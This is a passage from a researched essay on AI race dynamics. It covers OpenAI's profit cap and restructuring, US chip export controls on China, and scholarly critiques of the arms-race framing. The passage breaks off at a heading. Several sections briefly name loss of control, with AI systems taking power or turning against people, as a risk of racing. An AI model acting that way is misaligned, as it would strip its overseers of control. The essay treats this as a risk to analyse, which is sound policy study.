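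In the event of an extraordinary success, the cap was much stricter than the windfall clause. Once investors reached their limits, they would have no financial reason to want the company to race for more. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the cap was partly meant to keep the company from risking the release of something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited profit. Investors and employees also signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their returns. OpenAI said that, to avoid a race, it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing.

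OpenAI also promised to share some of the power. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that the non-profit alone would govern any AGI. Three years earlier, he had speculated that a successful OpenAI might capture all the future value in the universe, which he said was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal and AI experts, non-profit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quoted both statements to oppose the company's next restructuring.

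### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to take control of the business away from the non-profit, which would become a separate charity. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it decided to leave the non-profit in control, but it still intended to abolish the profit cap. In a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

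Altman's reason has some merit, since close competition should make an enormous profit for any one company less likely. But in that case the cap would rarely apply, and keeping it would cost investors little. Yet the open letter cited reports that recent investors had made their money conditional on removing the cap, which suggests they thought it might cost them a good deal. This does not show that Altman's reason was insincere, but it fits a change of interests at least as well as a change of belief.

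OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

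In many cases of ordinary success, this arrangement gives the public more than the cap would have, because the non-profit had reportedly held only about 2% of the equity. In an extreme success, it probably gives the public far less. If every investor had reached the old cap and the company had then gained another $1 trillion in value, the non-profit would have owned the whole increase. A 26% stake would bring it $260 billion, plus the value of the warrant, which OpenAI has not disclosed in full. Extreme success is also when a promise to share matters most for a race. The critics added in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the warrant could give the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

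The Foundation also lost its exclusive right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. The Foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors and, through its Safety and Security Committee, to stop the release of a model. Weissman, a critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because the non-profit had never imposed its values on the business. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no resistance (Not For Private Gain, 2026). This is evidence of some independence, although delaying a product harms a company much less than letting a competitor take the lead.

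Since then, OpenAI has mostly offered philanthropy and access to its products. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI risks. In April 2026, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, promised "universal prosperity" through cheap, widely available AI and suggested that governments might need new economic models to let everyone share in the gains, which leaves most of the responsibility for redistribution to governments. Neither document commits the company to give up a fixed share of an extraordinary profit.

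### Whether the promise to yield still stands

In the restructuring, the attorneys general required the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this one of the key concessions. But OpenAI did not put the promise to stop competing into the company's certificate of incorporation, and the critics concluded in their 2025 statement that the promise therefore does not legally bind the company.

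Altman's 2026 principles do not mention the promise in OpenAI's Charter to step aside and help a competitor finish first. He wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. That might involve a joint pause, but it would not oblige OpenAI to help a competitor finish first. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it still held to the promise, and to explain how it was preparing to keep it.

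OpenAI's leaders would still judge whether a rival had met the condition. Most of them sit on both boards, so the people responsible for the Foundation's mission also have duties to the company's shareholders. To reduce this overlap, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two Foundation directors to be off the company's board within a year. After ten months, only Kolter was off it. OpenAI's leaders may have to judge a rival soon, since Altman had said that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's current term and that OpenAI had many strong competitors. If one of them pulled ahead, OpenAI could still avoid yielding by deciding that the rival was not close enough to AGI or not careful enough.

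Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, claiming that it had illegally abandoned its non-profit mission, and later asked the court to undo its restructuring. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the case, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The court therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI had broken its earlier promises. Musk said he would appeal, and an antitrust question remained open.

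Musk was an awkward person to enforce a promise made to humanity. He ran a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that he had agreed in 2018 that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit arm. The public, whom the promises were supposed to benefit, usually has to rely on the attorneys general to act for it.

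## A national lead as a security goal, 2017 to 2022

While OpenAI was promising to yield to careful rivals and researchers at Oxford were designing the windfall clause, governments began to treat AI as a matter of national security. They worried about weapons, surveillance and the supply of computer chips, and said little about superintelligence. Within five years, the United States had cut off China's access to the most advanced chips.

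### China's plan and Putin's remark

On 20 July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan aimed for a "first-mover advantage" in AI and set goals for three dates. The goals in the table come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), an English version by specialists in Chinese technology policy.

| Year | Where China should stand | Core AI industry | Related industries |
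|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. To reach that size, the core industry would have to grow by about 21% a year throughout the 2020s, which is ambitious but recognisable as industrial policy. None of the targets was AGI. The State Council did want research on brain-inspired computing, and on combinations of people and machines whose learning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but it included these in a long list with virtual reality, self-driving cars and service robots.

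The State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. It also left companies to choose their own technical approach. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) pointed out that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

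The State Council also wanted AI to strengthen national defence, and it told civilian and military researchers to share platforms and results. It called for AI that was safe and controllable, with a system for assessing AI security in place by 2025. Foreign readers could therefore see the plan as a programme for economic growth, a bid for military power or even an opening for talks on safety.

Six weeks later, on 1 September, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge as it shares nuclear technology. Within days Elon Musk, who had signed the Asilomar principles, wrote on Twitter that competition between nations for superiority in AI would be the most likely cause of a third world war. Putin's remark committed Russia to nothing, and the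 American discussion came to focus mainly on China.

### The American reception

The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" in a sponsored article that compared the AI contest with the space race. Technology companies soon found the comparison with China useful. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Both examples come from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

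The companies were speaking to people who already had other reasons to worry. The Trump administration named China a "strategic competitor" in its 2017 National Security Strategy, during a wider quarrel over trade and military power. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an article in *Wired* in October 2018, more than a year after the Chinese plan. The plan gave American officials a date and a stated ambition to cite, but relations were getting worse anyway. Even without the plan, officials would probably have come to see a technology with so many military uses as a security problem.

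### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through a 2018 defence bill. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. Its *Final Report* lists 15 commissioners, including Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. The Pentagon has since given all four companies multibillion-dollar contracts. Another commissioner, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute.

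*The Final Report* records that the commission's legal mandate was to advance AI in order to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". With that mandate, the commissioners were unlikely to recommend that rivals build AI together. They approved the report unanimously on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

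They considered China the first country since the Second World War to challenge the technological dominance on which American economic and military power rested. They called China an AI peer, wrote that its "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans", and concluded that the United States had to win. But they rejected the comparison with the race to the moon, because AI is not a single breakthrough. Their idea of winning therefore differed from a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Without a finishing line, a country has to keep renewing its lead, but it may still recover after a year in second place.

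The commissioners wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They asked for $40 billion to expand AI research, which they called a "modest down payment", and expected federal spending eventually to reach hundreds of billions, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. They also recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Funding grew more slowly than they wanted. By Transformer's figures, the Pentagon's AI budget request slightly more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

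The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. The Biden administration abandoned that standard eighteen months later because it thought a two-generation lead was too small.

### From a relative lead to the largest possible lead

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, announced the change on 16 September 2022 at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Schmidt had founded after the commission closed. Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the United States had used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said this no longer suited the times and that, because so much else depends on advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

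A sliding scale preserves the gap between the best chips and those China can get, while a fixed ceiling widens it for as long as China can't make faster chips itself. Suppose each generation of chips is twice as fast as the one before. Under a rule that keeps exports two generations behind, China can always buy chips a quarter as fast as the best. If the government instead bans exports of anything faster than today's best chip and never raises the limit, the best chip will be 16 times as fast as the best legal export after four generations.

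Earlier that year, the United States and its allies had imposed severe technology restrictions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Sullivan also claimed that Russia had resorted to putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls had a new use, which was to "impose costs on adversaries" and wear down their armed forces, in addition to keeping dangerous goods out of the wrong hands.

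The speech was only partly about AI. He listed three important families of technology: one that included AI, microelectronics and quantum computing, then biotechnology and clean energy. He did not argue, as later advocates of a lead would, that being far ahead would give American developers time to make their systems safe.

### The October 2022 export controls

Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the new controls. Bureau officials said at a public briefing that the rules reflected Sullivan's aim of as large a lead as possible, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

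The table gives the main thresholds. The chip and supercomputer limits come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and the factory limits come from its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

| What needed a licence | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Chips, and computers containing them | Data transfer to and from other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second, and a processing score of at least 4,800 |
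| Goods for supercomputers in China | At least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet |
| Goods for factories making logic chips | Non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below |
| Goods for factories making DRAM memory | Half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |
| Goods for factories making NAND flash memory | 128 layers or more |

The processing score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large AI models, performs 312 trillion, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it fell just inside the controls. But the controls covered only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated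 as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, and so needed no licence.

The bureau would presume denial for most applications, but factories in China whose owners were based in the United States or certain friendly countries could get a case-by-case decision. The rule also covered many chips that foreign companies made with American technology or software. "U.S. persons" needed a licence to help produce advanced chips in China, even if the goods involved were entirely foreign. The bureau also extended the restrictions on 28 organisations already on a trade blacklist to cover more foreign-made goods. The organisations included the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii and the National University of Defense Technology.

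The 2022 rule did not control model weights, the learned numbers someone would need to copy a trained AI system. Transformer's account of the October controls wrongly includes them. The rule covers the software and technical knowledge for making the restricted chips, computers and equipment, and it mentions "modifiable weights" only in defining certain hardware units. The government first announced controls on the weights of some closed models on 13 January 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Akin Gump's legal summary, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025), lists that control as new.

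### The case for a lead

The bureau's main reason was military. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for jamming and electronic warfare, and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Four of the 28 organisations had links to supercomputers that American officials believed China used in nuclear explosive work. The bureau also cited an intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

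These are reasons to keep chips from weapons laboratories, but to justify controls on a whole country, the bureau relied on "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. If a civilian buyer might pass a chip or its results to the army, an exporter can't tell a harmless sale from a dangerous one, so checking each customer no longer works. The argument is serious, but it has no obvious limit, since it would apply to almost any technology an army might want.

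Supporters of a lead also feared complacency. The political scientist Michael Horowitz warned in 2018 (quoted by He and Heeks) that the United States might take its superiority for granted and lose it, as Britain's Royal Navy did with the aircraft carrier. Robert Work expected AI tools to be "weapons of first resort" between great powers, according to The Debrief's *U.S. Unprepared For Coming AI Threat, National Security Commission Finds*.

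Surveillance was another concern. In a July 2021 speech, Sullivan described how authoritarian governments had turned the internet to their own purposes. He cited "Skynet", a Chinese surveillance network, and said that it and other programmes combined hundreds of millions of cameras with facial and gait recognition, according to a White House transcript (2021). The bureau repeated the charge in 2022, adding that China used such tools "without regard for basic human rights". The bureau's threshold was poorly suited to this problem, however, because China had already built those systems and recognising faces needs far less computing power than training the largest models.

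The third argument was about dependence. Sullivan (2021) recalled in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the United States had more than 35% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and had taken that advantage for granted. The Department of Commerce argued in a speech that the loss of manufacturing had left the country "overly dependent on China" for critical goods, a danger that the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed. The CHIPS Act of August 2022, which provided $52 billion for American chipmaking and research, was the direct response. Dependence is a good reason to build factories at home, but a much weaker reason to deny chips to China, since China depended on the United States for those chips.

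### The objections

China's need for American chips gave the United States influence, and critics of the export controls worried about losing it. A government can threaten to cut off only what it still sells, so a ban limits its later threats and gives the customer less reason to behave well. The United States could still offer to restore access as part of a bargain, but a policy of keeping the largest possible lead leaves it little to offer.

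A related worry was that China would learn to make what it could no longer buy. It had listed high-end chips among its weaknesses in 2017 and was already trying to catch up, but the controls gave Chinese companies, which had generally preferred to buy Nvidia's chips, a strong reason to buy from Chinese suppliers and help them improve. The bureau had anticipated this, so it restricted chipmaking equipment as well as chips. But the United States had acted alone, and Dutch and Japanese companies also made essential equipment. The bureau said only that it had briefed and consulted close allies, and that it would replace its controls if an international export regime adopted common ones. Until other suppliers joined, the controls could cost American firms sales without denying China the machines. In ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022), lawyers for some of the affected businesses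 expected "total chaos for a while".

China also learned something about American intentions from the controls. Lamb (2022), writing for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, saw an "ideological Cold War mentality" in the American security strategy of that October, and Chinese officials used similar language about restrictions on technology. Beijing had an obvious interest in saying so, but Sullivan had publicly recommended a tool that the United States had just used against a country at war, and Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) described the new approach as "technology containment". The controls widened the gap in capability but probably also raised enmity, and in the 2013 race model these have opposite effects on safety. International relations scholars criticized the arms race picture as a whole.

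### How far AGI figured

Little of the evidence that policymakers cited about what AI could do concerned general intelligence. In China, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, seems to have made the strongest impression. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* in 2017 that the match had been a kind of Sputnik moment for officials. When the State Council described the state of the field, it cited China's progress in speech and image recognition and its rank of second in the world for AI papers and patents, but did not mention the match.

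OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020 added to US policymakers' interest in AI, according to Transformer. Yet neither Sullivan in his 2022 speech nor the bureau in its reasons for the controls mentioned GPT-3 or AGI. The bureau cited supercomputers, weapons and surveillance, as well as China's stated goal, from its 2017 plan, of leading the world in AI by 2030. The controls restricted the chips China needed to carry out that plan.

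Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

Transformer nevertheless argues that fear of a rival reaching AGI first partly motivated the 2022 controls, and it names officials with ties to the AI risk community who worked on them. The stated reasons were enough to explain the policy without AGI, though officials may well have had private reasons that they left out of a legal document. Transformer itself says that ideas such as imminent AGI and decisive strategic advantage spread among senior officials after ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, nearly eight weeks after the controls.

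## International relations scholars question the arms-race picture

By the time of the export controls, some scholars had spent five years arguing that "AI arms race" was a poor description of what countries were doing. Some worried that the phrase itself might help bring about the contest it described. Others thought AI was the wrong kind of technology for an arms race, or that people were overrating China.

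### The critique of 2018

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished talk of an AI race from an actual race. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, such as laboratories competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing its plan to lead. An actual race could encourage developers to skimp on safety or make conflict more likely, but they thought the talk carried risks too. The 2013 race model omits the effects of talk because it assumes that teams are already racing and that their enmity is fixed. If talk can raise enmity, a politician who announces a race makes one more likely, even if none existed.

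Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who had warned about American complacency, called AI an enabler in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile. Software that tags holiday photographs does much the same job as software that picks out objects in drone video. AI's military importance depends on how well armed forces use it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first wanted its planes mainly as spotters for battleships, while the Japanese and American navies turned carriers into mobile airfields.

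In the 2013 model, the first team to build AI determines the outcome for everyone. Horowitz asked how quickly the technology would spread. If military AI is developed from commercial products, rivals can soon copy it and the first mover gains little. If it comes from defence research, or needs more computing power than most countries can afford, the leaders keep their advantage for longer. Horowitz did not claim to know which would happen. He considered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, so his argument does not settle whether superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage.

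*The Algorithms of August* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, used the same comparison to predict many AI arms races among many countries. After the Trump administration published its AI action plan in July 2025, *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, raised the objection again, criticising the plan for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

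But an enabling technology can still change who has power over whom. In 1790, China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing output and Europe about a quarter. By 1900, after the industrial revolution, Europe had 62% and China 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. The comparison with engines and electricity is a good reason to doubt that a few months' lead will be decisive, but falling behind can still be harmful.

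In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, an essay from November 2018, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding asked whether the United States was falling behind. They noted that Google returned fewer than 300 results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. Eric Schmidt had predicted in 2017 that China would catch up by 2020 and be ahead by 2025. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, whose book they were reviewing, thought China's huge supply of data would help it match or overtake the United States.

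Zwetsloot and colleagues replied that data is much less interchangeable than oil. Records of what Chinese readers click on help a company predict clicks but have little effect on the military balance. They also distrusted announced budgets. Other analysts had cited China's $150 billion semiconductor fund as evidence of its strength, but the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, less than half of what Samsung spent on its chip business in 2017 alone. In the 2013 model, each team has a single capability score, and in one version every team knows all the scores. Real governments have to estimate a rival's strength from evidence such as announced budgets, and they can badly overestimate it. Zwetsloot and colleagues feared that such mistakes would push governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early. They still wanted the United States to compete by funding basic research and stopping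 illicit technology transfer.

Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, published a research agenda for AI governance that August. He divided the field into the technical landscape, AI politics, and ideal governance. The 2013 model takes the technology as given and covers one part of the politics. In July, Zwetsloot (2018) had compiled a reading list of other material scholars could draw on, including the history of arms control, economic models of innovation, and comparisons with nuclear, cyber and biological technology.

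Later modelling also complicated the 2013 results. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models states that can deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. The weaker state waits until it has caught up if hostility is moderate or it is far behind. If hostility is high and the gap is small, it gambles for an advantage by deploying the technology before it knows how to make it safer, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the 2013 model, by contrast, the risk is highest when teams are evenly matched and know each other's strength. Whether a wider gap makes a race safer therefore depends on assumptions that nobody has tested on real AI programmes.

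### A defensive lead that looks like a threat

Governments can also end up in a race that none of them wanted. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this problem, the security dilemma, in 1978. A state that acts to protect itself can make others feel less safe, and their response can leave it less safe too. Sarah Kreps applied the idea to AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the think tank RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

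Suppose American engineers build an AI system purely for defence, to find flaws in their own power grid and military networks before foreign hackers do. But the system can probably find flaws in Chinese software too, and Chinese officials can't tell from pictures of the data centre whether it is doing so. If they trust the Americans and are wrong, they could lose their networks in a crisis. So they build a similar system, perhaps in secret. American officials discover it and conclude that they were right to want a lead. Two governments that only wanted to be safe have created the enmity that the 2013 model starts from.

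Counting missiles helped the nuclear powers judge each other's strength, but much of the progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computers. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors could verify an AI treaty only by looking deep into a country's military and economic secrets, because civilian and military systems are often identical. They therefore propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. For example, a watermark on an American system would reassure Chinese officials only if the Americans couldn't run the same system without it, which is hard to guarantee for software.

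### How uncertainty can lead to war

War destroys things that both sides value, so some deal is usually better for both than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that states may still fail to reach one if they disagree about who would win. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both give the first country a 60% chance of winning, it expects 50 from a war and the second expects 30, so a 60–40 split is better for both. Now suppose each has a secret AI programme and is confident in it. The first puts its chance of victory at 80% and expects 70 from a war. The second puts its own at 60% and expects 50. Together they demand at least 120, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both.

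Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect such disagreements over AI. Tests of AI capability are imprecise, and a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already broken into its systems. In a crisis, leaders may have to decide quickly using a flood of AI-generated data, some of it deliberately false. A losing state might even automate its decision to launch nuclear weapons; the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

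A war could also start without disagreement about present strength. If one state expects its rival to gain an overwhelming advantage next year, it has little reason to trust a deal made today and may prefer to fight while it still can. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this is likely for now, because officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, attacks on a foreign AI programme might fail, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might provoke a similar gamble. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, warned in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that winner-takes-all thinking in Washington increased the risk of a conflict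 over Taiwan.

### Whether speed would make AGI safer

Kreps argues that a shorter wait for AGI might be safer, because the most dangerous time is the period before it arrives, when nobody knows how far anyone else has got. In 2025 she assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI arrives, it might help leaders avoid blundering into war by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect an economy.

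Kreps assumes that governments can see roughly what their rivals are doing from published test results or signs of how much computing power they use. She admits a state that discloses its progress could lose out to one that doesn't. This seriously weakens her argument, because racing gives every state a reason to disclose less. Her argument supports openness more clearly than speed, since a fast race in secret could leave states with just as much uncertainty and less time to resolve it.

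In the next essay, Brundage considered speed a danger in itself. He had worked on AI policy since commenting on Bostrom's book in 2015, and he expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a model back for many months, but by 2025 their reports typically described external testing that lasted days or weeks. Brundage acknowledged that better testing methods explained some of the change, but not all. This is some of the most direct evidence that companies behave like the teams in the 2013 model, though it concerns competition between firms, not countries.

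### Whether AGI would undo nuclear deterrence

Fearon disputes the main reason for a national race, the fear that whoever gets AGI first could dominate everyone else. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of catastrophe. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one, so economic growth from AGI would not let the United States or China safely invade the other.

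To escape this situation, a state would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one launched. A disarming strike would require finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. A plan with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, would succeed only about 37% of the time. The target could also add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks, or move its weapons at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a harbour or a nuclear torpedo, and Russia has already developed a long-range torpedo of this kind, partly because it fears American missile defences.

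Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he argues that people can't sensibly compare policies if they may imagine any power at all for AGI. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be probable. People before modern medicine could hardly have imagined viruses, yet biological warfare became a real danger. This is a fair point about superintelligence, but it does not show that any particular way of disarming a nuclear power would work.

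Even if Fearon is right, being second could harm a country. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and he accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on the island. A small improvement in first-strike capability might also frighten a rival into building more weapons. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack. The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, published earlier in 2025, relies on a similar fear. Fearon worries more about small groups using AI to make biological weapons or spread distrust, and he has no settled view on AI systems that turn against people.

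### Why winning might not pay

That last danger matters most to Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, and to the philosophers and political scientists who followed them. Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing, a decisive military advantage, also makes the race extremely dangerous, because rivals would have strong reasons to stop a state from gaining one. They list the main risks as great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that a state that races may lose, start a war, or lose control of what it builds. Loss of control is the new risk, because the weapons in earlier arms races could not take power for themselves.

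Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, show how this risk changes the calculation. They represent the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The middle column below gives their payoffs; only the order matters. The last column subtracts an invented penalty for the shared danger from each side's payoff, 2 points if one side races and 3 if both do.

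| Who races | Your payoff in the usual argument | Your payoff with the shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Only you | 4 | 2 |
| Only your rival | 0 | −2 |
| Both | 2 | −1 |

Racing is always the better choice in the middle column, but in the last column it is better only if your rival races too. With the last column's numbers, holding back is better if you think there is more than a 50% chance that your rival will also hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and add that a state can influence what its opponent does. If the shared danger were smaller, the usual argument for racing would apply again. If it is large enough, though, the best American policy depends heavily on whether China is racing.

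### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects the story that China is racing to superintelligence in order to "translate this to lasting geopolitical dominance". He had helped distinguish talk of a race from an actual race in 2018. China could still want a powerful AI industry or a better army without contradicting his claim. Technology companies had reason to promote the story, but its truth depends on what China does.

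China's published plans mostly concern using AI, not reaching superintelligence first. The "AI+" plan that the State Council issued in August 2025 targets more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026 to 2030 Five-Year Plan also emphasise spreading AI through the economy. China's computing power is spread among competing companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and among many data centres that local governments supported. A government that wanted superintelligence above all would probably concentrate its best chips, which are scarce, in fewer places.

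Investment is harder to interpret. China announced a trillion yuan for AI and robotics, but spending can fall far short of an announcement, as it did with the 2014 semiconductor fund. Chinese authorities have also published a safety framework, updated in September 2025, that covers AI escaping human control and helping people make weapons of mass destruction. But a government can worry about these dangers and race anyway, as some American advocates of a lead in AI do, so the framework is weaker evidence against an arms race than the dispersed computing power.

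Some evidence, most of it from companies, supports the arms-race picture. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, has said that its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate aim. Despite American restrictions on chips, DeepSeek released a model called R1 in January 2025 and reported that it was comparable to one of OpenAI's best on several tests. Leading Chinese models have since tended to trail the best American ones by months rather than years.

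These facts make it hard to argue that nobody in China is trying to build AGI, but they are much weaker evidence of a state-led race, since companies in both countries pursue AGI for profit and prestige. A government that can direct its companies could later turn a commercial effort into a national one, and the smaller the gap between the two countries, the less warning the United States would have. Public plans are also limited evidence about secret ones. The claim that China is not racing is too broad, because Chinese companies are competing to build AGI, but so far there is no good public evidence that their government has made reaching superintelligence first a national priority.

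### What a state-led race would look like

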